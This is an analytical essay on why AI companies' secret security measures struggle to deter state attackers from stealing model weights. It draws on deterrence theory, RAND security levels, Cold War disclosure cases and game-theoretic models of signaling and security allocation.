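# Why defenses that must stay hidden struggle to deter state attackers

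## What must an attacker believe before a defense deters it?

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an action by convincing them that they would lose more than they gain from it. Most people know the idea from the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but it applies to anything one party wants another to leave alone, such as a border or a bank vault. It now matters to AI companies because foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal what those companies make.

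A state attacker, meaning a government intelligence or military service or a group working for one, decides whether to attack an AI company based on how strong it thinks the company's defenses are. It has to guess, because much of what protects a computer network from spies works only while the spies do not know about it, and outsiders cannot easily check the rest. A company can therefore spend heavily on security and still fail to deter anyone.

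### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of learned numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model would take similar sums, plus the data and the know-how. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run it. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

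A thief can also use a stolen file at once. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research of its own, whereas a stolen training technique helps only a state that has the chips and engineers to apply it. Thiergart (2025) adds in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centers, that a thief can remove the developer's safety training, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. Theft on this scale has happened before. China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, and the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property alone, according to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

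The best-known warning that AI companies invite such theft came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the leading American labs protected their secrets about as well as an ordinary startup, with thousands of people able to access the most important ones and hardly any background checks. He conceded that GPT-4's weights would do little for China, but warned that a rival who stole a future model able to automate AI research could use it to build the next one, eliminating an American lead of years.

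Saying that weak security "invites" theft can mean two things. The first is that weak security lets a theft succeed, and the evidence for this is fairly good. RAND lists serious breaches at organizations that had invested far more in security than a young AI company, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. (The cases it knew of in which a leading AI model escaped were leaks onto the internet from Meta and Mistral, not known thefts by states.) The second is that weak security draws attempts that stronger security would have discouraged. Aschenbrenner's essay gives less support to this claim. He expects Chinese espionage to intensify as China realizes how valuable advanced AI is, and asks only that the laboratories' security stay ahead. On his account, China makes attempts because the technology is valuable, and the defenses determine whether those attempts succeed.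 For defenses to affect the number of attempts as well, the state has to form a view of them and act on it.

### Stopping an attack and discouraging one

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling, distinguishes "fending off assault", which is defense, from "making someone afraid to assault you", which is deterrence. For example, a prison meant to keep criminals out of mischief is more successful the more of them it holds, while a prison meant as a threat succeeds when few people end up there, which depends on whether would-be offenders understand the consequences. Hardening a target, or making it more difficult to break into, is defense in this sense. A filter that silently blocks an intrusion works as a defense, but it can deter only attackers who know or suspect it is there.

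Companies benefit from deterring attacks because no company can stop all of them. RAND scored how feasible each method of attack is for a single operation, and warned that the odds of at least one success rise with the number of operations. If each attempt against a company has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 18%. Deterring some attempts therefore reduces the risk even for a very well-defended company.

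Glenn Snyder gave the field its other basic distinction, between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) set out to bring deterring an attack and defending against it into one theory. Denial convinces the attacker that an attack will probably fail, while punishment convinces the attacker that it will suffer afterwards. For an AI company, denial covers everything that stands between a spy and the model weights. Punishment would mean criminal charges, sanctions or some other reprisal, and governments control nearly all of these.

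According to Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, most classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment. An invader can see the troops in its path, while a threatened penalty depends on whether the defender will still be willing to impose it when the time comes. This argument applies poorly to computer security, because an attacker cannot count the rules a company's software uses to flag unusual downloads the way an army can count tanks across a border. Denial loses much of its advantage over punishment when the attacker cannot verify the obstacle either.

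Mazarr's survey also reports that three decades of later research have stressed the aggressor's perceptions, which determine whether deterrence works. The real prospects of the attack matter only as far as they shape those perceptions. For example, Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 after persuading itself that it could win. Attackers can also overestimate a defense, so they may leave a weakly defended company alone if everyone believes it is well defended.

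### The attacker's calculation

Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), defines deterrence as making someone believe that the costs to them will exceed the benefit they expect. Written as a rule, a state attacks if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *F*

where *p* is its perceived chance of success, *V* is the value it puts on the prize, *C* is the cost of the attempt and *F* is the punishment it expects. That last term is itself a product: the chance, in the attacker's estimation, that someone will identify and punish it, multiplied by how much the punishment would hurt. Dividing both sides by *V* gives the break-even chance, (*C* + *F*) / *V*. Above that perceived chance of success the attack looks worth its cost, and below it the state does better to stay at home.

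Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to a state, and the attempt and the expected punishment together cost it $50 million. The attack then breaks even at a 5% chance of success (50 / 1,000). Suppose also that attacks succeed 1% of the time against strongly defended companies and 20% of the time against weakly defended ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the attacker believes about the company | Perceived chance of success | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Decision |
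|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is strongly defended | 1% | $10 million | −$40 million | Stays away |
| It is weakly defended | 20% | $200 million | +$150 million | Attacks |
| Either is equally likely | 10.5% | $105 million | +$55 million | Attacks |

The bottom row shows an attacker that cannot tell the two companies apart and thinks both kinds equally likely. It averages 1% and 20% to get a 10.5% chance of success, more than twice the break-even chance, so it attacks whichever company it faces. If that company is the strong one, the attacker can expect to lose $40 million. The strong company's defenses still stop 99 attempts out of 100, but they do not deter the attacker from making any of them.

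The attacker's perceived chance of success is 1% × *s* + 20% × (1 − *s*), where *s* is its confidence that the company is strong. It stays away only if this chance is below 5%, which requires *s* to exceed 15/19, or about 79%. A vague impression that the company takes security seriously is therefore not enough to deter it.

The threshold depends on the cost of the attack and the value of the prize. RAND observes that for states the marginal cost of an attack is far below its full cost, because they build their tools and access in advance and reuse them many times. If the total expected cost in the example fell to $25 million, the break-even chance would drop to 2.5%, and the attacker would need to be 92% sure that it faced the strong company before it gave up. A larger prize also lowers the break-even chance. With a $5 billion prize and the original cost, it is 1%, which is the strong company's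 true rate of failure. If the prize were any larger, a state that knew everything about the defenses would still attack, so better information can deter only where the defense is good enough relative to the prize.

Even a strong company may not be able to reach 1%. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private security effort, China could probably still steal the weights of a highly advanced model if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project would bring the probability down to single digits. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns an extremely determined attacker, but it suggests that the strong company in the example is very well defended.

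The rule also simplifies how states decide. It assumes that a government cares only about average outcomes, but in practice a service may dread a public scandal far more than a wasted budget. Mazarr notes that leaders often go to war because they feel they have to act, and that some have attacked despite clear evidence that the defender was superior. A state convinced that its survival depended on catching up in AI might behave the same way, which the rule would represent as a very large *V*. Still, most espionage is more routine than that. Nye compares harmful conduct in cyberspace to crime, which governments deter imperfectly and never expect to abolish. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* says that a major intelligence agency will get through most defenses given time, but that good defense together with the threat of punishment can still change its calculation.

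### RAND's attackers and security levels

People who work on AI security mostly use RAND's scale rather than crude labels like "strong" and "weak". RAND sorts attackers' operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each numbered to match the strongest category of attacker it should stop.

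| Category | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with good access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
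| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The last two rows cover state attackers. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. It assumes that the thousand people in an OC5 operation have expertise years ahead of anything public, in human intelligence and physical break-ins as well as hacking. They can also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, and its power to intercept communications and give its agents legal cover. The running example's $50 million falls between the OC4 and OC5 budgets. An OC5 operation that spent its full budget would cost as much as the entire prize in that example, so a state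 would mount one only for weights it valued much more highly.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and prompt software updates. At SL2 the company keeps the weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3 it assumes that the attacker may already be inside. It runs a program against insider threats, requires several people to approve sensitive actions, monitors constantly for anomalies, and has elite outside teams test it by attacking. Higher levels add measures that change how a company operates, including completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take five years to develop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference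 Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities in which some links can physically carry data in only one direction. These facilities would have limited connectivity, and operators could not freely change the software. In an essay for the think tank IFP, the team behind the 2024 report has called for a national effort to reach SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, though companies were saying little in public.

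A state weighing an attack can't read its odds of success from RAND's scale, which attaches no probability of breach to any level. RAND defines the levels by whether a system can "likely thwart" most operations of a given class, and its wording is weaker at the top, where an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The grading rests largely on the judgment of experts, who agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the public never hears of most top-end state attacks, and RAND thinks it prudent to assume that its assessments understate the threat. IFP's essay also predicts that AI models will give more power to groups with few resources, so a budget that buys an OC3 operation today may buy a more capable one later.

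### What a company keeps secret

RAND published its lists of measures, but outsiders cannot see which of them a given company has adopted, or how. RAND accepts this, writing that companies hold information "they cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally".

A good part of a serious security program is what strategists call clandestine, meaning that it loses much of its effect once the adversary understands it. SL3 includes honeypots, decoy systems that look valuable but have no legitimate users, so accessing one reveals an intruder. An intruder who knows which servers are decoys can avoid them. Similarly, a thief who knows how large a transfer triggers anomaly detection can copy the weights in smaller pieces. Even SL2 includes a small secret of this kind, a private string of text that the company adds before every user's request to make the model harder to manipulate.

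Other information stays secret because it would reveal weaknesses to an attacker. SL3 companies keep a register of known risks and commission regular tests of their own defenses, and the results show where to break in. The names of people with access to the weights also stay secret. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job applicants as attack methods, and for each of these an attacker must first know whom to approach or which job to fill.

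Tracing an attack after the fact also relies on secret methods, and Nye warns that disclosing a method can make it useless in future cases. When North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the American government at first avoided fully explaining how it knew who was responsible, and technical experts were openly skeptical. Their doubts eased after a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source of intelligence.

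Many defenses, including encryption and rules that require two people to approve an action, would still work if attackers knew about them. If a network can physically send out no more than one megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte file over it takes about 93 days, even if the thief knows about the limit. RAND put GPT-4's weights in the range of terabytes. But the more basic of these defenses appear at the lower levels of RAND's scale, and an attacker can assume that any serious company has them. The difference between a company that an attacker breaches 1% of the time and one it breaches 20% of the time probably depends largely on monitoring, decoys and the handling of insiders, which an outsider cannot observe.

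## Why does neither hiding a defense nor claiming to have one deter?

Armed forces faced this problem long before AI companies did. Some of their most valuable equipment works only while the enemy does not understand it, yet they would also like the enemy to fear it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the conflict with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has secretly built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. The machine does not deter a rogue American general from ordering an attack, because he has never heard of it. When the Soviet ambassador tells the Americans about it, one of their generals dismisses the claim as "an obvious commie trick".

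The Soviets could have announced the machine in advance without weakening it because, like a new tank, it did not need secrecy to work. Green and Long are concerned with clandestine capabilities, which do need secrecy. Such a capability deters nobody while it stays hidden. If its owner merely claims to be able to find the adversary's submarines, for example, the adversary probably won't believe it. If the owner proves the claim with a demonstration, the adversary may learn how to counter the capability, which would then be of little use in war or as a deterrent.

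The strong company in the running example faces the same choice. If it says nothing, the attacker keeps its original estimate of a 10.5% chance of success and attacks. Suppose the company instead demonstrates its defenses thoroughly enough to remove the attacker's doubts, but also teaches the attacker enough to raise its real chance of success from 1% to 4%. The attacker stays away because 4% is still below the break-even chance of 5%. If the demonstration raised the chance to 6%, the attacker would attack, and it would succeed six times as often as if the company had kept quiet. Even at 4%, the demonstration would help a state that valued the weights at more than $5 billion. That state would have attacked anyway, and its attempts would now succeed four times as often.

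### When a secret is worth giving up

Much of the earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this is too strong, because states can gain from revealing them during a long peacetime rivalry. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, explains that losing a secret during a crisis or war can mean losing a battle, but in peacetime the political gains from looking strong may outweigh a military loss that matters only if war comes.

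Green and Long propose two tests for deciding whether to reveal a hidden capability. The first is how unique the capability is, since an owner with other ways of doing the same job loses less by exposing one of them. The second is how well the adversary could respond, which depends on its bureaucracy as well as its engineers.

Their clearest case for secrecy is CANOPY WING, an American electronic warfare program of the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, it was meant to disrupt the Soviet military's command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The United States gave no hint of the program because it would have been extremely valuable in a war and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

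The opposite case came in 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and the Reagan administration revealed that the United States had intercepted Soviet air defense radio traffic. The disclosure exposed Soviet lies about how the plane had come down. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defense command was powerful enough to resist an overhaul. The administration therefore gave up little by revealing the intercepts, but it gained a propaganda victory rather than deterrence.

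Submarine tracking falls between these two. During the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. It kept this ability secret because it feared the Soviets would build quieter boats. A spy ring eventually revealed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020) connects the quieter boats with John Walker, whose ring sold American secrets for nearly 20 years.

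The United States did reveal some of its submarine hunting, however. Time's Cold War article *Power Play on the Oceans* describes American hunters pouncing on Soviet submarines in "informal exercises" designed to give the Soviets a healthy respect for the US Navy. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements would have led any reasonable analyst to infer that the Navy was targeting Soviet missile submarines. The Soviets could therefore know that the Americans were hunting their submarines without knowing how the Americans found them.

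The United States went further with stealth aircraft by disguising how they worked. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, announced in August 1980 that the country was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". According to Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, the Pentagon did not show the public a stealth aircraft until November 1988, five years after the F-117 became operational. Meanwhile, Green and Long write, American intelligence apparently fed the Soviets false details about how stealth worked. It had learned from a French source, the Farewell Dossier, which Western technologies the KGB was trying to steal, and could tailor the deception accordingly. The material probably contained enough truth to convince the Soviets that stealth was real, but not enough to help them defeat it. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could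 counter stealth.

It is hard to say how much any of this deterred. Green and Long claim only that the partial disclosure of stealth may have strengthened deterrence. The clearest Soviet reaction Mahnken reports is an 8% annual increase in the military's air defense budget. That suggests the Soviets believed in stealth, but not that they abandoned any plan because of it. The motives for disclosure were also mixed, since Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. These cases are good evidence about how secrets lose their value, but much weaker evidence about whether revealing them prevents attacks.

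### Which secrets to reveal, and how much

Mahnken, who heads a defense research institute in Washington, calls the deliberate use of such revelations selective disclosure. He wants it not only to deter rivals but also to provoke them into wasting money on countermeasures. In a shorter article with the same title, Mahnken (2021) lists five considerations: how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly it could find a counter, how much effort that would take, and how soon the owner could field something new. He observes that techniques with quick counters, such as code-breaking and electronic warfare, have historically been among the most closely guarded secrets.

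The strategist Bernard Brodie had reached a similar rule early in the Cold War. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, he advised against displaying any weapon, however effective, that an opponent could counter fairly quickly. He allowed a rare exception when a rival was about to attack and was counting on one particular weapon. Revealing a device that defeated that weapon might then delay the attack by several months, which could be worth losing the secret.

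Brodie also pointed out that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. Once a rival knows this, it can learn little else of value without blueprints, detailed photographs or accounts of how the engineers solved their problems. A state can therefore say a good deal about what a weapon can do. Holmes makes the same suggestion to Green and Long, writing that a navy could show that it can hit ships precisely from a certain distance while keeping the technical data on its missiles and sensors secret.

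Disclosure can also encourage others to build the same thing. Allison and Herzog raised the risk of technology spreading in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), a response to Green and Long, who replied in the same exchange. Brodie's example was the atomic bomb. Its use at Hiroshima gave the Soviets an intense desire to copy it, and from then on secrecy could do little more than delay them and make their bomb less efficient. He thought that revealing a revolutionary American submarine might also backfire, because the Soviets could hope to copy it and would have more use for it than the Americans. A capability that is difficult to counter can therefore still be unwise to reveal if the rival would benefit from owning one.

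A state can also fake a demonstration. In 1983 and 1984, the United States tested an interceptor meant to destroy incoming ballistic missiles. According to Mahnken, the test's directors planned to fake a hit by blowing up the target if the interceptor came close, but in the first three tests the interceptor missed by too much. For the fourth, they removed the explosives and illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. Soviet leaders took American missile defense seriously, though Mahnken attributes this to American technology in general rather than to the rigged test. The Defense Department ended the deception partly because discovering it would have given the Soviets reason to doubt American technological superiority altogether.

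### When the secret is a company's defense

All of these examples involve governments, and most involve weapons. An AI company is protecting a file from theft, which changes the calculation in several ways.

A company's adversary can often respond to a revealed defense much faster than the Soviet Union could. The Soviets had to design and build new submarines to escape American tracking. A thief who learns about a company's decoy servers and detection rules can work around them the same day, so these defenses resemble CANOPY WING. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building resembles the tank. By Green and Long's test of how well an adversary could respond, a company can safely reveal the physical limit and should conceal the decoys. But the decoys and detection rules are also much of what separates a strong company from a weak one, so the defense a company can safely reveal does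 less to distinguish it.

Companies do better on the test of uniqueness, because they can move decoys or rewrite a detection rule far more cheaply than a navy can replace a method of tracking submarines. A company could therefore describe how it caught an intruder last year and then change the method. The attacker would learn that the company had been competent but would still have to guess what had replaced the old method. According to Mahnken, a record of hiding capabilities and later revealing them may create a reputation for having others in reserve. A company that has never caught a state attacker can't build a reputation this way, because it has no real successes to reveal.

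Companies also have no peacetime, whereas Green and Long's argument for revealing secrets relies on a long rivalry in which the capability may never be used in battle. Foreign intelligence services can attack a company's network on any day of the year, so a disclosure starts to hurt the company immediately. Its defenses are also in constant use, and attackers can learn about them from each failed attempt, so secrecy only slows their learning.

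A company knows less about its adversary, too. While the United States was developing stealth aircraft, it had a spy, Adolf Tolkachev, inside a Soviet radar design bureau. A 1985 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Officials could therefore judge fairly well how much a disclosure would help the Soviets. A company usually has no source inside a foreign intelligence service, so it has to guess unless its government helps.

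A company also can't easily copy the deception. False details about a stealth aircraft went to Soviet spies, but false details about a company's security would also mislead its customers, investors and government. Mahnken cites a 1993 *New York Times* headline reporting that the rigged missile test had fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin. That leaves an honest company with Holmes's advice, which is to describe what a defense achieves but not how it works. The US Air Force did something like this in 2014 when, partly to deter interference with American satellites, it disclosed a secret program of satellites that monitor others. But an attacker has to take the company's word for what its defense achieves.

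The risk that others will copy a disclosed defense is a weak objection to disclosure here. If other AI companies copy a good defense, the company that invented it loses little and the industry becomes safer. A foreign government that copied it could better protect its own networks, which might frustrate American intelligence agencies but would not make the company's model easier to steal.

Apart from its effect on deterrence, secrecy also keeps people outside a program from pointing out its flaws. Brodie writes that Asdic, the British device for detecting submarines with sound, was secret enough to prevent general discussion of its limits, and that Britain relied on it so heavily that it neglected to build escort ships. Holmes adds that weapons tend to disappoint users who never practice with them under realistic conditions. The secret may also have leaked already. The CIA's *Ultra and the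 Walker Case* suggests that the Germans in the Second World War trusted their Enigma cipher partly because they wanted to, and that Americans may have made the same mistake before the FBI arrested Walker in 1985. A company that made this mistake would be relying on defenses that its most capable attackers already knew how to avoid.

### Why a free claim changes nothing

A company that will not show its defenses can still claim that they are good. In the running example, half of all companies are strong and half are weak. If every company claims to be well defended, the claim is as likely to come from a weak company as from a strong one, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The attacker still estimates its chance of success at 10.5%, and it attacks.

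Now suppose that only strong companies make the announcement. The attacker can believe it and leaves those companies alone. But a weak company could get the same protection by making the same announcement, so weak companies have a reason to join in. As more of them do, the announcement becomes less believable and deters attackers less.

Some weak companies can bluff without drawing an attack, because the attacker stays away as long as it is at least 79% sure that it faces a strong company. With equal numbers of strong and weak companies, that holds if no more than 4 in every 15 weak companies (about 27%) bluff. Nothing in the example keeps the number that low, however, because a weak company that admits to being weak is certain to be attacked, so it can do no worse by bluffing.

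Economists call this kind of claim cheap talk, because making it carries no penalty and nobody can check it. Real companies do face some risk, since customers or investors may sue over a specific lie about security. They can avoid most of that risk with a vague statement such as "we take security extremely seriously", but a company with weak security can say the same thing without lying.

Even people on the same side have trouble with unsupported claims. Green and Long report that many players in American war games lack clearance for the most secret programs. The organizers tell them only that a capability exists and will work, and one war-gamer called the result "magic pixie dust". Attackers have more reason to be skeptical, because the company making the claim wants to scare them off.

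Appearances are also weak evidence of a defense's strength. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships during the Cold War. Soviet designers piled missiles, guns and antennas onto the decks in plain view, while American ships carried superior missiles hidden inside their hulls. The Soviet ships looked more formidable but were worse by the measures that matter in battle. Similarly, a company that invests in visible defenses may deter more attackers than one that invests in effective ones, at least until someone tests its defenses.

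### A model of signals that nobody can check

In the running example a free claim achieves nothing at all. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, ask whether that is always so. The three RAND researchers built a mathematical model of a conflict in cyberspace between one attacker and one defender. Its defender is more like a government than a company, because its strength lies mainly in its ability to hit back. They revised the paper for publication as *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), which has the same main results. The game runs in this order:

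1. Chance makes the defender strong or weak. The defender knows which it is, and the attacker knows only the odds.
2. The defender announces that it is strong or that it is weak. It can say either at no cost.
3. The attacker hears the announcement and decides whether to attack.
4. The defender sees whether its alarm goes off. The alarm is more likely to sound after an attack, but it can miss one, and it can also sound when nothing has happened.
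5. The defender decides whether to retaliate.

In an attack, the attacker gains 1 unit and the defender loses 1. If the defender retaliates, it recovers part of its loss and the attacker suffers a penalty, and both amounts are larger when the defender is strong. Retaliating against an attacker that did nothing hurts both sides.

Welburn and colleagues look for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own. In every equilibrium, there is some chance that the attacker attacks. If it never did, every alarm would be false, so the defender would stop retaliating, which would make attacking safe. In most equilibria, the attacker therefore attacks with some probability between 0 and 1, and the defender is similarly unpredictable about retaliating.

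There is also no equilibrium in which the defender always tells the truth. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the attacker would attack 33% of the time if it knew the defender was strong and 41% of the time if it knew the defender was weak. If the attacker believed announcements, a weak defender would call itself strong to be attacked less often. With other numbers, a strong defender would prefer to be thought weak. In either case one type of defender gains by lying, so the attacker cannot simply believe what defenders announce.

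Announcements can still carry some information. Under certain conditions there is an equilibrium in which strong defenders always say that they are strong, while weak ones say so only part of the time and otherwise admit to being weak. It requires that the defender's alarm be fairly reliable, that defenders not be strong too often, and that a weak defender's retaliation be fairly mild. In the same numerical example, 40% of defenders are strong. The alarm sounds after 80% of attacks, and 45% of the time when there has been no attack. The paper's formulas then give these results:

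| Announcement | How often the attacker hears it | Chance that the defender is strong | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | 67% | 60% | 87% |
| "Weak" | 33% | 0% | 41% |
| Average of the two | | 40% | 71.5% |
| For comparison, announcements that mean nothing | | 40% | 77.2% |

Signaling reduces attacks from 77.2% to 71.5%, which is the paper's evidence that cheap talk can deter. All of the reduction comes from weak defenders who admit that they are weak. They retaliate only after an alarm, and not always then, so the attacker can lower its risk of punishment by holding back, and it attacks less often. The attacker attacks more often after hearing a claim of strength, because a defender that makes this claim in this equilibrium retaliates every time, whether or not its alarm has sounded, so the attacker gains nothing by holding back.

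The size of the benefit also depends on which equilibrium signaling is compared with. With the same numbers, the model has another equilibrium in which announcements are meaningless and the attacker attacks only 41% of the time. Attacks are more common with signaling than in that equilibrium. Welburn and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how the two sides would reach one equilibrium rather than another, so the model shows that free signals can reduce attacks, but not that they usually would.

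Welburn and colleagues' strangest result is that a defender may want to be attacked more, which they call "anti-deterrence". In a second numerical example, signaling raises the chance of attack from 26% to 73% but slightly lowers the defender's average loss, from 0.260 to 0.249. When attacks are common, fewer of the defender's retaliations hit an innocent party, a mistake that causes large losses. The extra attacks also fall disproportionately on strong defenders, who recover the most by hitting back. Weak defenders end up worse off than without signaling.

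The model is of little use to an AI company. Its defender benefits from extra attacks only because retaliation makes up for most of the damage, but a company whose weights a foreign state has copied cannot get them back by retaliating.

The more hopeful result is also hard to apply to a company's defenses. Welburn and colleagues suggest that "retaliation" could mean stopping an attack in progress, which would bring the model closer to this case. A strong company would then be one that is good at throwing intruders out. But the equilibrium in which announcements carry information depends on mistaken retaliation hurting a potential attacker that has not attacked, and a state that has not broken into a company loses nothing when the company locks down its servers over a false alarm.

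The algebra shows that this matters. Let *c* be the penalty that a weak defender's retaliation imposes on a guilty attacker, *v* the harm that mistaken retaliation does to an innocent one, *a* the chance that the alarm sounds after an attack, and *b* the chance that it sounds without one. Two of the conditions for the equilibrium are

*c* < 1 + *v* and *a* × *c* > 1 + *b* × *v*

If *v* is zero, the first condition requires *c* to be less than 1. The second requires *a* × *c* to be more than 1, so *c* must be more than 1, because *a* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. No value of *c* satisfies both conditions, so this equilibrium does not exist for a company that can only throw intruders out.

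Welburn and colleagues propose, as a next step, studying signals that require the sender to give something up. Their example is a state with a stock of single-use cyber weapons. They note in their research summary, *Insight on the Strategy of Cyber Deterrence Through Game Theory* (2019), that using such a weapon risks making it useless afterwards. The state could use up a few to show that it has more, which would be hard to imitate for a state that had only a few. A company has no such weapons, but it could look for claims that outsiders can check, or for signals that a company with weak defenses would find too expensive to imitate, such as published spending on security.

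## When does a defender gain by publishing its defenses?

If the attacker believes what a company shows it, a strong company can distinguish itself from a weak one by publishing its defenses. Merely claiming to be strong would not work, because a weak company could make the same claim. The remaining danger is that the attacker also learns how to get past the defenses. Most research on this trade-off concerns terrorists and burglars, and some of the models support openness more than a security officer might expect.

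### The advantage of moving first

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, modeled a defender with several places to protect and an attacker that must choose one of them. Bier (2005), in an earlier report also called *Choosing What to Protect*, explains the simplest version, which has two assets:

1. The defender divides its spending between the assets. Spending more on an asset lowers the chance that an attack on it succeeds, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.
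2. The attacker sees how well the defender has protected each asset.
3. The attacker strikes the asset that offers it the larger expected gain, meaning the chance of success multiplied by what the asset is worth to it.

The defender knows what each loss would cost it, but can only guess how much the attacker wants each asset.

In this model, protecting one asset pushes the attacker toward the other. Suppose an attacker values two of a company's files equally, but losing the first would cost the company $10 million and losing the second $100 million. Attacks succeed 1% of the time on the first file and 5% on the second, so the attacker chooses the second and the company's expected loss is $5 million. If the company weakened its protection of the first file until attacks on it succeeded 6% of the time, the attacker would switch, and the expected loss would fall to $600,000. Bier concludes that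 an asset can be too secure, even when the extra security is free.

The company can steer the attacker like this only if the attacker sees its defenses. If the company kept them secret, an attacker who guessed that the first file was poorly protected would go after it, so the company would do better to tighten that file's protection. An attacker who foresaw this would return to the second file.

A defender can do at least as well by publishing its allocation of defenses as by keeping it secret. In equilibrium, the attacker has already anticipated the allocation the defender would choose in secret and picked its best reply, so announcing that allocation changes nothing. The defender may be able to do better by publishing a different one.

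In the simplest version, the attacker loses nothing by attacking, so it always strikes somewhere. Bier then adds a loss from attacking, which can include the punishment the attacker expects. Some attackers now choose not to attack because they expect to lose more than they gain. This is the same comparison as in the running example.

The result depends on the model's assumption that publishing defenses tells the attacker its odds of success without changing them, because those odds depend only on how much the defender spent. This assumption matters a great deal for an AI company. It is reasonable for a thick wall, but a detection rule stops fewer thieves once they have read it.

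### When hiding works better

Bier discusses several other situations in which secrecy may be better than disclosure, though she did not analyze them formally. The simplest involves air marshals, the armed guards who travel on some passenger flights. If an airline could put a marshal on every flight, it would do best to make them visible. If it has enough for only one flight in twenty, publishing the list would let hijackers choose one of the other nineteen, while keeping it secret means they face a 5% chance of meeting a marshal on any flight. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a defender can spread its spending as thinly as it likes, and a marshal can't be divided among flights. A company whose best investigators can examine only a few employees' activity each week faces the same problem. It should keep secret whom it will check next, even if it announces that it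 makes such checks.

Hiding can also help a strong defender by letting the attacker make a mistake. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a police station that guards three districts. It has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. An attacker who strikes an unpatrolled district gains 12 points in A or B and 2 points in C, and the police lose the same amount. If a patrol is there, the attacker gains nothing and the police lose nothing.

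If the police always reveal how many patrols they have, on two-patrol days they must spread the patrols so that no district is more tempting than the others, and they lose 1.5 points on average. Suppose instead that the second patrol wears plain clothes. The attacker sees one patrol every day and cannot tell which days have two. On two-patrol days the police can cover A and B completely and leave C empty. The attacker still strikes A or B, because they look better than C on average, and the attack fails. The police lose nothing on those days, and they lose 6 points on one-patrol days under either policy.

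The hidden patrol makes attacks fail but does not deter anyone from attempting them. Guo and colleagues prove that hiding defenses does at least as well as publishing them when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but publishing can do better in other cases. For example, if the police earned 8 points for catching someone in district C, they would benefit from showing both patrols and drawing the attacker there.

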